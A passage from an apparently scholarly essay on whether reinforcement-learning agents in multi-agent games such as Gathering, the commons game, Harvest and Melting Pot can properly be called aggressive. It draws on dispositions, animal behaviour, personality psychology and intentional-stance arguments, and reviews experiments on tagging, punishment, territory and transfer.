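The claim of a context-bound tendency is close to trivial for any policy with high beam use. A policy that fired often at the end of training will, if its weights are unchanged, fire often when researchers return it to the same world. Saying that it fires because it has a tendency to fire there adds almost nothing. Molière mocked this kind of explanation through a character who says that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The claim still has some content, because a researcher would have to check that the firing depends on the rival, and the beam-use rate also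 counts shots at nobody. But Loukides and the Utrecht writer could accept it without changing their other views. They have reason to deny only the stronger claims that the policy has a general tendency or a motive.

Fragility is closer to a general tendency than to a context-bound one. A fragile thing may break when struck, twisted or shaken, and most metaphysicians accept that one disposition can have several triggers. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whose proposal the encyclopedia also covers, treat dispositions as a matter of degree. On their account, something is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the detailed ways someone might strike it, and one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of them. This suits policies, whose aggressiveness also comes in degrees. A tendency is then context-bound if it shows up in a high proportion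 of cases from one version of Gathering, and general if it shows up in a high proportion of cases from many games. But nobody has a principled way to count the cases, for glasses or for policies. The experimenter chooses the test worlds, and a narrow choice can make any policy look generally aggressive or generally peaceful.

### What drives a policy after training

The best argument for the disposition view is that a trained agent acts without using the reward. During training, the reward changes the agent's weights through the update rule. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, further rewards have no effect on the agent. An agent in Gathering takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the image it receives does not show its score. If somebody deleted the line of code that awards a point for each apple, the agent would go on chasing apples and shooting rivals exactly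 as before.

So when a trained agent fires, the immediate cause is the image it observes together with the weights that training produced, not any reward that follows. As the artifact view holds, the designers' choice of reward explains why the weights have the values they do. But predicting what the agent will do next, in this world or another, requires looking at the policy.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained system need not care about reward at all. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no obvious reason to want to press it, because training has not strengthened thoughts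 about buttons. Turner also compares training with evolution, which selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it as such. Turner adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies it.

In Gathering, reward was correlated with apples and, where apples were scarce, with the rival's absence. Training could have produced a network that responds mainly to apples and fires only when a rival is about to take one, or a network that responds to rivals as such. The second network might keep firing in a world where removing rivals gains it nothing, so ordinary self-interested training could produce a general tendency to attack. The argument from fixed weights shows only that something in the network drives the shooting, not which of these responses it is.

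The strength of the argument also depends on the algorithm. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, whereas Gathering's agents learned estimates of future reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) records an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A deep Q-network does pursue reward in a sense, since it picks the action with the highest estimate, but it learned those estimates during training and stores them in its weights. If the designers changed the reward after training so that each apple subtracted a point, an agent with frozen weights would keep collecting apples. The argument from fixed weights therefore holds for Gathering, even though Turner's essay does not strictly cover it. It is weaker for a program that plans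 by simulating outcomes and scoring them with its reward function before each move, because the reward function then affects the decision.

In a 2023 post, Turner recommends calling the product of training a "policy" rather than an "agent", because "agent" suggests planning and goals before anyone has shown that the network has them. According to Turner, the field adopted "agent" for reasons unrelated to evidence about how trained networks work inside. Turner would accept the word for a policy that turns out to search through possible futures for ones that meet some goal. If "aggressive" implies a motive, it too should be used only when there is evidence that the policy has one.

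One reader replied to the post with a reason to expect goals in some of these networks. Supervised learning corrects every output, which leaves the network little freedom. In reinforcement learning, rewards are often rare and delayed, so the network has to learn long sequences of useful steps with little guidance, and an internal goal might help it connect those steps. Tagging fits this description because it brings no reward until the agent collects the apples. That makes a motive more plausible than it would be if each hit scored a point, but this is a conjecture about what training favours, and Leibo and colleagues did not examine their networks for internal goals.

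### How biologists use the word

Biologists call animals aggressive without first determining what the animals feel. *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004), a review of research on animal personality, defines aggressiveness as the tendency to attack other individuals and applies the word to spiders.

The best-known model of animal fighting has even less psychology in it. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals of the same species so often settle their disputes without serious injury. In the simple version that later became standard, two animals compete for a resource worth $V$. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt. A "dove" makes threatening displays but retreats if the other animal attacks. An injury costs $C$, and two hawks are equally likely to win. The average payoffs to the animal in each row are:

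| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| **Dove** | $0$ | $V/2$ |

If a share $p$ of the population plays hawk, neither strategy does better than the other when

$$p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)\,V = (1-p)\,\frac{V}{2}.$$

This simplifies to $p = V/C$, provided that the loss from an injury, $C$, is greater than the value of the resource, $V$. With $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, for example, 40 per cent play hawk and the average payoff is 1.2 per contest, whereas a population of only doves would average 2. If $V$ is greater than $C$, hawk is the best response to either strategy and the doves disappear. The payoffs are then in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues found the same order in most of the versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas.

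This model predicts how much fighting there will be from two numbers about the situation, which should appeal to critics of the word "aggression", but those numbers don't determine what any individual is like. The equilibrium share of 40 per cent could mean that four animals in ten always play hawk, or that every animal plays hawk in 40 per cent of its contests. Counting fights alone would not distinguish these populations, even though only the first contains animals that are more aggressive than the rest. According to Sih and colleagues, theorists think that a lasting mixture of pure hawks and pure doves is unlikely in the basic game, because such mixtures are usually unstable. It becomes more likely when flexibility has disadvantages or when being predictable is an advantage. For instance, if others watch an animal's contests and learn that it always fights, it may have to fight less often.

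Biologists study individual differences by comparing the same animals in different situations. They call it a behavioural syndrome when those differences carry over from one situation to another. Animals with an aggression syndrome still adjust to circumstances, but those that are more aggressive than others in one situation tend to be more aggressive in the next as well. Suppose, similarly, that three policies fire on 30, 20 and 10 per cent of steps where apples are scarce, and on 12, 8 and 4 per cent where apples are plentiful. The change in payoffs cuts every rate by 60 per cent but leaves the policies in the same order. The game would then explain the change in the average rate but not the differences between policies, so the Utrecht slogan that it all depends on the game would be only partly right.

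One of the earliest examples comes from Felicity Huntingford's work on sticklebacks in the 1970s. Males that were more aggressive towards other sticklebacks were also bolder towards predators, and Huntingford suggested that sex hormones might influence both. Funnel-web spiders that are quick to attack prey are also quick to attack intruders, and the more aggressive ones kill more prey that they don't eat. In one species of fishing spider, some females apparently attack every male that approaches, and so never mate. The researchers suspected that a fierce appetite, which helps young females when food is short, carries over into adulthood, where it does harm. An agent that shoots other agents even when there are enough apples for everyone would be a similar case.

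Funnel-web spider populations with a history of scarce food evolved higher aggression than populations with plenty, much as the agents in the Gathering experiment learned to fire more when apples grew back slowly. But the spiders from food-scarce populations were more aggressive in several contexts, which would justify speaking of a general tendency. The Gathering experiment couldn't have revealed such a tendency because it used only one game with one weapon.

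However, animal syndromes are not always broad. Sih and colleagues report that some studies found correlations across domains as different as feeding and mating, while others found them only within one domain. Syndromes can also depend on an animal's surroundings. *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* (2026), a study of poison frog tadpoles, cites one group's finding that sticklebacks showed syndromes only in ponds they shared with predators. But among the tadpoles, those that moved more in unfamiliar surroundings also left their shelter sooner, and this link did not differ significantly between those that had met predators and those that had not.

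Huntingford, Tamilselvan and Jenjan also distinguish temporary states from long-lasting differences, either of which can make one fish attack more than another. This distinction is easier to apply to networks than to fish. Gathering's agents have no short-term memory, so a temporary internal state can't explain why one behaves differently from another. If two of them, with their weights fixed, rank their actions differently in response to the same image, the difference is lasting.

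### How consistent people are

Psychologists have long argued about the same question in humans, in what they call the person–situation debate. Walter Mischel started it in 1968 with *Personality and Assessment*. He reviewed studies that measured how people behaved in different situations, and found that the correlations between one situation and another seldom rose much above 0.3. At that level, behaviour in one situation accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in another. In a series of tests from the 1920s, the schoolchildren who cheated in one setting were often not the ones who cheated in another.

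In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argues that calling somebody courageous or honest without qualification means predicting that they will show the trait reliably across many relevant situations, including ones that do little to encourage it. The psychological evidence suggests that few people meet this standard. Doris thinks that people do have narrower traits, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. A policy's tendency to be aggressive where apples are scarce and the rival is in range is context-bound in the same way.

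By Doris's standard, a policy's use of the beam in worlds where resources are scarce is weak evidence of an aggressive disposition, because attacking increases reward there. Situations where attacking brings no gain, or where the agent would have to attack by some other means, provide better evidence. A policy that stays aggressive in those situations has a tendency that its present rewards do not explain.

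Defenders of personality traits replied to Mischel that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, and that people look much more consistent when their behaviour is averaged over many occasions. Mischel himself came to emphasise a different kind of stability. At a summer camp, Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright found that individual children had characteristic patterns of aggression. One child might regularly lash out when an adult gave a warning but not when another child came over, and a second child might do the opposite. Averaging over all situations would have hidden these patterns. A policy could likewise fire reliably at rivals near apples and never at rivals elsewhere, which would be a real fact about the policy but not a general tendency.

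The debate also gives a reason not to hold machines to a standard that people fail. If "aggressive" required the same behaviour in every situation, it would describe hardly anyone. A reasonable requirement for a general tendency is that differences between policies carry over to new situations more than chance would predict. How strongly we describe a policy as aggressive should depend on how far those differences carry over.

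### Habit, intention and the intentional stance

A policy could meet that requirement and still have no motive. Researchers on animal learning distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. A rat's lever pressing is goal-directed if the rat presses because it expects food and currently wants it. The pressing is a habit if, after long practice, the sight of the lever is enough to trigger it. Experimenters can tell the two apart by making the food unattractive and watching whether the rat still presses. Gathering's agents are closer to the habitual rat, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledged. Their learning method is "model-free", meaning that they learn to predict how much reward tends to follow an action, but not what the world will look like afterward.

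Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can still have intentions of a limited kind. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. Ashton and Franklin point out that people do many things intentionally without deliberating first, so the absence of planning can't rule out intention. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They suggest that a model-free agent's reward function supplies something like the wanting, and that training supplies something like the belief, because it made the agent more likely to choose whatever led to the outcome. They concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

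Duff offers another test, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. Ashton and Franklin propose looking for something like disappointment in agents that estimate the value of their situation. Nobody has reported this test for Gathering, but if an agent's estimate of future reward dropped when it fired and its rival survived, that would suggest the agent was, in this limited sense, trying to remove its rival. Because the reward comes from apples, the removal would be a means of getting them. Ashton and Franklin count necessary means as intended, so by their standard an agent in Gathering could intend to remove its rival without being hostile to it.

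Ashton and Franklin also conclude that a model-free agent may have intentions only when it is considered together with the environment in which it trained. This is compatible with the argument from fixed weights, which locates the cause of the shot entirely in the network and its input. The weights are enough to explain why the beam fires at this moment, but to say what the firing is for, one also has to know what it achieved during training.

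Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" sets a more generous standard. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Most people do this with a chess computer, because they can't follow its calculations but can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win. For Dennett, if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to discover. He gives the example of a chess programmer who complained that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. This usefully described how the program played, although nothing in its code stated that rule.

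The chess story also shows that the intentional stance cannot establish that a policy has a motive. A motive here means something inside the policy that represents outdoing or harming rivals and guides its choices, and the chess program contained nothing that corresponded to its apparent opinion about queens. Another reader of Turner's post pointed out that treating a system as an agent may be a good way to predict it, but that this is very different from claiming that the policy itself does the kind of thinking one would expect of an agent.

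In Gathering, the intentional stance doesn't favour one motive over another. Someone could predict the same shots by supposing that the agent wants its rival gone, or that it wants apples and treats the rival as an obstacle. A simple rule of firing at red squares near apples might predict them equally well. Dennett could answer that the best description is the one that keeps working in new situations, where these three would predict different behaviour. Without a beam, an agent that wanted its rival gone should try something else, such as blocking its path. An agent with only the simple rule should shoot at a harmless red object beside an apple. The game that Leibo and colleagues ran couldn't distinguish the descriptions in these ways, because the beam was the only weapon and a red square meant a rival.

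## Whether disabling a rival is attack, punishment or defence of territory

Many later games include a beam like the one in Gathering, and researchers do not agree on what to call its use. Leibo and colleagues called it aggression. Other studies, several co-written by Leibo, describe much the same action as conflict, exclusion, policing, punishment or social sanctioning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) documents a collection of test games for multi-agent learning and uses the neutral verb "zap". It notes that players in one berry-picking game could use the beam to punish each other or to compete over berries.

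*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a scenario in which fourteen agents share an orchard with two visiting bots that zap often and harvest unsustainably. The recommended solution is to zap the bots whenever they come too close to a patch of apples. Both sides perform the same action, so the action alone is not enough to classify one side as aggressive and the other as protective.

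### The commons game

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a world where apples can run out. In Gathering, each apple grows back after a fixed time. In the commons game, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Chance within 25 steps |
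|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 22% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 72% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 93% |

The last column follows from the middle one if the number of nearby apples stays the same. Once agents have collected every apple in an area, none grow back there until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

A single hit from the beam removes a player for 25 steps. As in Gathering, the hit itself changes neither player's score. In earlier laboratory experiments, people could pay a fee to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues considered removal more realistic because it changes what happens in the game, not just the scores.

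The agents used the same kind of deep Q-network as in Gathering. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting its apples, so the learning method could produce restraint. In a group, if one agent leaves an apple to help the patch regrow, another may take it.

An individual's score says little about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures that later studies have adopted. Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. In a 1,000-step game, steady picking gives a value of about 500, whereas a group that picks steadily but runs out at step 500 scores about 250. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If agent $i$ collects $R_i$ apples and there are $N$ agents,

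$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{i} R_i}.$$

This is 1 if everyone collects the same amount. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, it is 1/12, or about 0.08.

Despite its name, the fourth measure, peace, is just the average number of agents in play, calculated as the total steps agents spend in play divided by the length of the game. If twelve agents land 120 hits in 1,000 steps, and those hits keep agents out of play for 3,000 of the 12,000 agent steps, peace falls from 12 to 9. A shot that misses raises the beam-use rate that Leibo and colleagues called aggressiveness, but leaves peace unchanged. Doubling the removal time would lower peace even if nobody fired more often.

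### How conflict saved the apples

Training went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents began by moving at random and picking whatever apples they came across. Tagging brought them no benefit, so they soon learned not to do it, and peace rose. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each game.

From about the 900th game, the agents were so good at finding and picking apples that they exhausted the supply. In a typical game at the worst point of this "tragedy" phase, no apples remained after about 500 steps. At that point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per game as when they acted at random.

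Recovery began around the 1,500th game, in the phase the researchers call maturity. The agents learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival left more for them. They then gradually learned to tag when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their pre-collapse levels.

Fighting could help because apples regrow more slowly when fewer apples are nearby. An empty spot with two apples nearby takes ten times as long to refill, on average, as one with five. Removing one harvester for 25 steps gives a dense patch time to replace most of what it has lost, and the remaining agents can pick from it without destroying it. Peace is measured as the number of agents in play, so its fall during the recovery is just the drop in the number of harvesters.

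When Perolat and colleagues repeated the training with the tagging beam disabled, sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often used up their apples before the end of the game. These agents had the same opportunity to learn restraint and mostly did not, which suggests that the fighting in the original training was more than a side effect of learned restraint. The result favours the interpretation in *Gossip Agents* (2026), which attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

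However, giving agents a beam does not guarantee a recovery. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the three phases with deep Q-networks, but agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, never left the tragedy phase, even with longer training and different settings. They suspect that PPO gets stuck because it learns only from what agents are currently doing, which by then is almost all greedy harvesting. Since the apples, rewards and beam were the same for both kinds of learner, this is further evidence against the simplest artifact view.

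### An owner, a hoarder or neither

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. This agent learned to control a particular area and keep the others out. It covered less of the map than they did but collected more apples. Apples generally stayed plentiful inside its area, while the other agents exhausted the supply across most of the map.

The agent gets its point when it picks an apple and cannot store any for later, so "hoarding", the word a journalist might use, does not fit well. It does leave apples unpicked and stop others from taking them, which is closer to hoarding, but the unpicked apples make new ones grow. Judging by the rest of the map, an agent that let everybody in would soon have nothing to pick. The unequal distribution is a better ground for complaint, because one agent keeps the productive land and eleven crowd onto what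 is left.

Perolat and colleagues describe the area as "privatized", in the economic sense that whoever has exclusive access to a resource owns it. Such an owner has a reason to conserve the resource, since only the owner will benefit from future harvests. In everyday use, ownership also implies that other people recognise a claim, or at least that some rule supports it. The commons game has no such recognition or rule. The agent has exclusive access because the experimenters gave it the only weapon, and it would presumably lose that access if they took the weapon away.

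"Territory", in the biologist's sense of an area that an animal defends, fits better, because the agent need not have a right to the area or want to deprive anyone. But the term implies that the agent fires because others enter the area. The published measurements support this only indirectly, since they compare how far agents roamed with how much they collected.

Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions, some with a single entrance and some with several. When every agent could tag, inequality was greater where a region was easier to close off. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. All twelve agents had the same abilities and the same reward for an apple, so the winner owed its position largely to having learned first, and its wealth does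 not show that it was a greedier kind of agent.

### When a hit counts as punishment

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a similar apple game called Harvest, with five agents and a beam that fines players instead of removing them. A successful hit costs the shooter 1 point and the target 50. Ordinary self-interested agents failed to preserve the apples. Hughes and colleagues then gave some agents an extra penalty for earning less than others, which they describe informally as a model of envy:

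$$\text{penalty}_i = \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0).$$

Here $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards count for less and less. The researchers got their best results with $\alpha = 5$. With five agents, the envious agent then loses 1.25 points per step for every point by which another agent is ahead, which is more than it loses by issuing a fine.

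In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable, although the group lost huge amounts to fines. Hughes and colleagues describe the fining as "policing" and as punishment of defectors. But envious agents penalise whoever is ahead, regardless of how they got there. The researchers also tested them in a game where two players were in separate rooms and one started with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed the richer player's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples and the richer player had done nothing wrong. The same preference produces useful policing in Harvest because the agents that get ahead there are often those that overharvest.

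Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tied punishment to an explicit offence. Eight players forage among 24 kinds of berry, one of which is poisonous. A hundred steps after a player eats it, the player's reward per berry falls from 4 points to 1. The delay makes it very hard for the player to work out which berry was responsible. In some versions of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and the other players see anyone who eats it change colour.

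When a player hits another with the beam, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked as a taboo-breaker, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Köster and colleagues count a hit on a marked player as enforcement and a hit on an unmarked one as "misdirected" punishment. Berries grow back quickly, so players have little reason to shoot each other over food.

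The agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked players, then got better at shooting marked ones, and finally started to avoid the taboo berries. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them avoid the poison more consistently and raised the group's total reward in the middle of training. The researchers suggest that this "silly rule" gave agents more practice at punishing.

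"Enforcement" is a reasonable name here because the shots follow offences and reduce them. But the designers defined the offence, displayed it in colour and rewarded agents for hitting the offender. Köster and colleagues note that their account does not require the agents to understand what a rule is. Anyone who rejects the word "aggression" in Gathering because payoffs explain the behaviour would have to reject "enforcement" in this game for the same reason.

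*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets the group determine what counts as an offence. An agent has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another agent is within range of its beam. Zapping the other agent counts as disapproval, and not zapping it counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of these events and uses it to train a classifier network to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. An agent receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for zapping when it does not.

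One of the games Vinitsky and colleagues tested was the berry-picking game described in *Melting Pot 2.0*. Berries ripen faster when more patches are the same colour, but half the agents prefer red berries and half green. Players also take on the colour they last planted and turn grey after eating, so others can recognise a freeloader. Groups with the classifier settled on one colour more often and earned more. Total zaps stayed about the same, so they conclude that the improvement came from a change in how agents used the beam. Agents that departed from the group's dominant colour had a higher relative risk of being zapped than in groups without the classifier.

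The change in targets is good evidence of something like a norm, but the definition alone isn't. It counts every zap as disapproval, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that agents also zap each other to compete for berries. They suggest that the classifier may at first learn simply that agents zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry. If so, the group's norm grew out of ordinary competition. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred.

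### What would justify each name

Biologists have faced the same problem with animals. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, start from Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker's three-part definition. One individual cheats, which lowers another's payoff. The victim accepts a temporary loss to harm the cheat. The cheat then cooperates more with the victim, who ends up better off. For example, male cleaner fish punish female partners that cheat a client the pair is serving.

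Raihani and Bshary argue that much of what researchers call punishment, especially in humans, may instead be a form of competition. People who harm someone at a small loss to themselves can improve their relative position even if the target did nothing wrong and never changes its behaviour. In one of the experiments they review, people who contributed nothing to a common fund punished others as much as contributors did. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, had 80 people play a strongly competitive game of this type. Players' contributions had no significant effect on how much they were punished, and the researchers concluded that players used the punishment option mainly to gain rank.

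These studies suggest looking at when an agent fires, whom it hits and what happens afterwards:

| | Competition | Punishment | Defence of territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A rival could take something the shooter could use | The target broke a rule or harmed others | The target entered a particular area |
| **Target** | Whoever is in the way | Offenders, more than others who are equally close | Intruders, whatever they did elsewhere |
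| **Effect** | The shooter gains while the target is away | The target offends less after it returns | Others stay out of the area |

By these criteria, most tagging in the commons game looks like competition, since it began when apples were scarce and each agent could gain by removing a rival. Perolat and colleagues do not report that agents singled out those who overharvested. They attribute the recovery to the absence of tagged agents, not to better behaviour after their return. Prisons can similarly reduce burglary by deterring would-be burglars through fear, or merely by keeping burglars locked up. Tagging could still deter agents to some extent, since over thousands of games they could learn to avoid places where others shoot them.

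The only agent with a beam best fits defence of territory, and Köster's agents best fit punishment. The envious agents in Harvest are harder to classify, because they are penalised when others do better than they do, but the fines they impose often discourage overharvesting.

An agent that disables a rival to punish it or defend territory can still be called aggressive. A robin defends its territory by attacking intruders, which fits the definition of aggressiveness as a tendency to attack other individuals. "Attack" describes what the agent does to another, and "punishment" and "defence" describe what the attack is for. The more specific names are useful because they lead to different predictions. An agent that only defends a territory should ignore rivals elsewhere, and one that only punishes should leave rule-abiding players alone even when they compete with it. Either agent would have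 a tendency to attack that depends on context, but calling the attack punishment or defence doesn't establish a motive.

### Whether tagging harms the group

Whether disabling a rival harms the group depends on how the apples regrow, so harm to the group may be a poor test of whether the act is aggression. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) describes aggression in Gathering as something that "wastes time and reduces total welfare". In its version of the game, apples return every 25 steps whatever the players do, so removing a player does not protect the supply. In the commons game, removing a player can prevent a permanent loss, and total welfare rose as conflict spread.

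Gallego had language models write the policies as computer programs, and ten copies of the same program played together. After each attempt, a model received either the average reward alone or the average reward plus measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The instructions described peace as the absence of aggressive beaming, although the formula counts the agents in play. Representative programs written with the fuller feedback divided the map into territories and never fired, while those written with only the reward also had rules for chasing and shooting wounded opponents. Gallego considers these rules a waste of actions. But efficiency was almost the same under both kinds of feedback, at 4.59 and 4.58 apples per step for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.53 and 3.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any harm from the fighting was small on average.

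The welfare gain in the commons game also needs qualification, because it is measured against a group that had ruined its own food supply. Perolat and colleagues estimated what players would earn if each chose between a trained policy that tags and one that does not. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the others chose, so self-interested players would all tag. But the group did best when seven players did not tag. Some tagging helped the group, but individual incentives led to more of it than was best for the group.

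Agents can also preserve the apples with less fighting. Caftory and colleagues replaced the reward for picking apples with one that a separate network learned from comparisons between whole games. When those comparisons favoured both efficiency and peace, five agents trained with PPO escaped the tragedy phase. They spent less time removed from play than agents trained for efficiency alone, and the group's harvest did not fall.

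## Whether game-trained agents stay aggressive when payoffs, partners or games change

An agent that attacks in the environment where it trained may only have learned that attacking earns reward there. If it has a general tendency to attack rivals, it should also attack after training has stopped, when the payoffs, partners or game change. Researchers have tried each of these changes, but they mostly recorded agents' scores and seldom counted attacks.

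### Changed payoffs

In the commons game, agents first tagged each other when apples were scarce, and later also when apples were more plentiful. But they were still learning, so they may have discovered that tagging increased their reward in those conditions too. A test of transfer has to fix the agents' weights before changing the payoffs.

Leibo and colleagues came close to testing whether agents stay aggressive under new conditions when they estimated greed and fear in Gathering. They paired policies trained in scarce and plentiful worlds at every combination of apple growth and removal time in the study, so many of the policies faced payoffs they had not encountered in training. Some partners were also new, because policies from scarce worlds had never trained with policies from plentiful ones.

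This was nearly a transfer test, but the researchers reported beam-use rates only for the worlds where the policies had trained. For the matches, they reported only the rewards $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. Pairs of shooters typically took turns tagging each other, so some policies evidently kept firing in some of the test worlds, but this doesn't establish that they fired where firing was no longer useful.

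Rewards alone could have gone a long way towards answering this. Suppose a patch yields more apples than two agents can pick, each agent picks one every two steps, and a shooter spends 10 steps aiming in order to remove its rival for 25. These are the invented numbers from the earlier calculation. Over 1,000 steps, a shooter from a scarce world would produce roughly these harvests:

| Pairing | If it keeps shooting | If it stops shooting |
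|---|---|---|
| Two peaceful policies, each ($R$) | 500 | 500 |
| Shooter against a peaceful policy ($T$) | 357 | 500 |
| Peaceful policy against a shooter ($S$) | 143 | 500 |
| Two shooters, each ($P$) | 179 | 500 |

The most informative number is $S$, a peaceful player's payoff against a shooter. When apples are plentiful, a peaceful player should do about as well against a shooter as against another peaceful player, unless the shooter keeps removing that player from the game. A persistent shooter would also collect fewer apples, which would make the game a Stag Hunt, with fear but no greed. The published chart plots each game's fear, $P - S$, against its greed, $T - R$, and neither difference gives the value of $S$ on its own.

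The agents would probably have kept firing to some extent whatever they had learned. An agent in Gathering with fixed weights and no memory cannot detect that apples now grow back faster. It responds only to its current view, which may look just like one from the environment with scarce apples when few apples are visible. A narrow habit could explain such firing, because the map, the beam and the rival's appearance all stayed the same, but the new payoffs could not.

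### Changed partners

Researchers have tested agents with new partners much more thoroughly, mainly using Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of games. Each test combines a "substrate", meaning a map with its objects and rules, with a "background population" of separately trained agents called bots. The agents under test can train in the substrate for as long as their designers like, but they don't meet the bots before the test and can't learn during it.

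In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, joined by a few bots, and in others they are the minority. Another test fills every place with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded this to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

For both releases, the researchers trained selfish agents, which received only their own reward, and prosocial agents, which received the group's average reward, for a billion steps each. The main score is the tested agents' average reward, rescaled for each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst agent usually acts at random, and the best usually trained on the test scenario itself.

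Selfish populations scored higher overall in both releases, but not in every game. Only prosocial populations did significantly better than random in Clean Up, where players can pick apples only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, prosocial populations also did best in games based on the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, and in two versions of the commons game.

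In the 2021 tests, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training in Stag Hunt, but scored closer to random with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* attributes this to overfitting in agents that had trained only with cooperators, which let defectors exploit them.

None of these scores measures aggression, because an agent can earn a lot by attacking others, by working with them or by picking apples efficiently. The agents' effect on the bots is more informative. The 2021 study measured it in scenarios where the tested agents were not the majority, excluding purely competitive games. On average, bots earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The main exceptions were games in which the prosocial agents had never properly learned the task.

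This is good evidence that a social difference between policies can persist when partners change. The prosocial agents had fixed weights and had never met these bots, yet the bots still did better with them than with selfish agents. But a bot may earn less beside selfish agents because they zap it, eat its apples or leave the river dirty. Melting Pot records events such as zaps between players, so researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from attacks.

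Overfitting to partners can also damage a skill while leaving the reward unchanged. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) studied a game in which two agents paint the tiles they occupy on a 100-tile board. An agent can also lock a tile so that its rival cannot repaint it, and the agent with the most tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents trained only against each other. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5 per cent of its test games against an opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won 21.6 per cent.

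Two random players would each win about half the time, so further training had made the agent worse than chance. This decline did not show in training, where the two agents had adapted to each other's way of playing and their games remained close to even.

The agent was still rewarded for gaining tiles and winning, and the result gives no reason to think it had become less competitive. It had lost the ability to beat an opponent unlike its training partner. Aggression studies face the same ambiguity, because an agent that rarely hits unfamiliar rivals may be peaceful, or it may have learned to aim only at one rival's habitual movements. The beam-use rate partly addresses this because it includes shots that miss.

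Replacing the training partner with a random player in a fifth of the games prevented the collapse. Over ten runs, the agents won an average of 77.1 per cent of games against a random opponent, with runs ranging from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. Singh measured the collapse in only one run, so its size is much less certain than the fact that it can happen.

Competitive skill can also transfer to new opponents. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded drones for winning races, and the drones learned to overtake and block. Their policies worked to some degree against opponents that were not in their training. Blocking a rival resembles aggression more than painting tiles does, but it helped the drones win, so the result is evidence of transferable skill but only weak evidence about motive.

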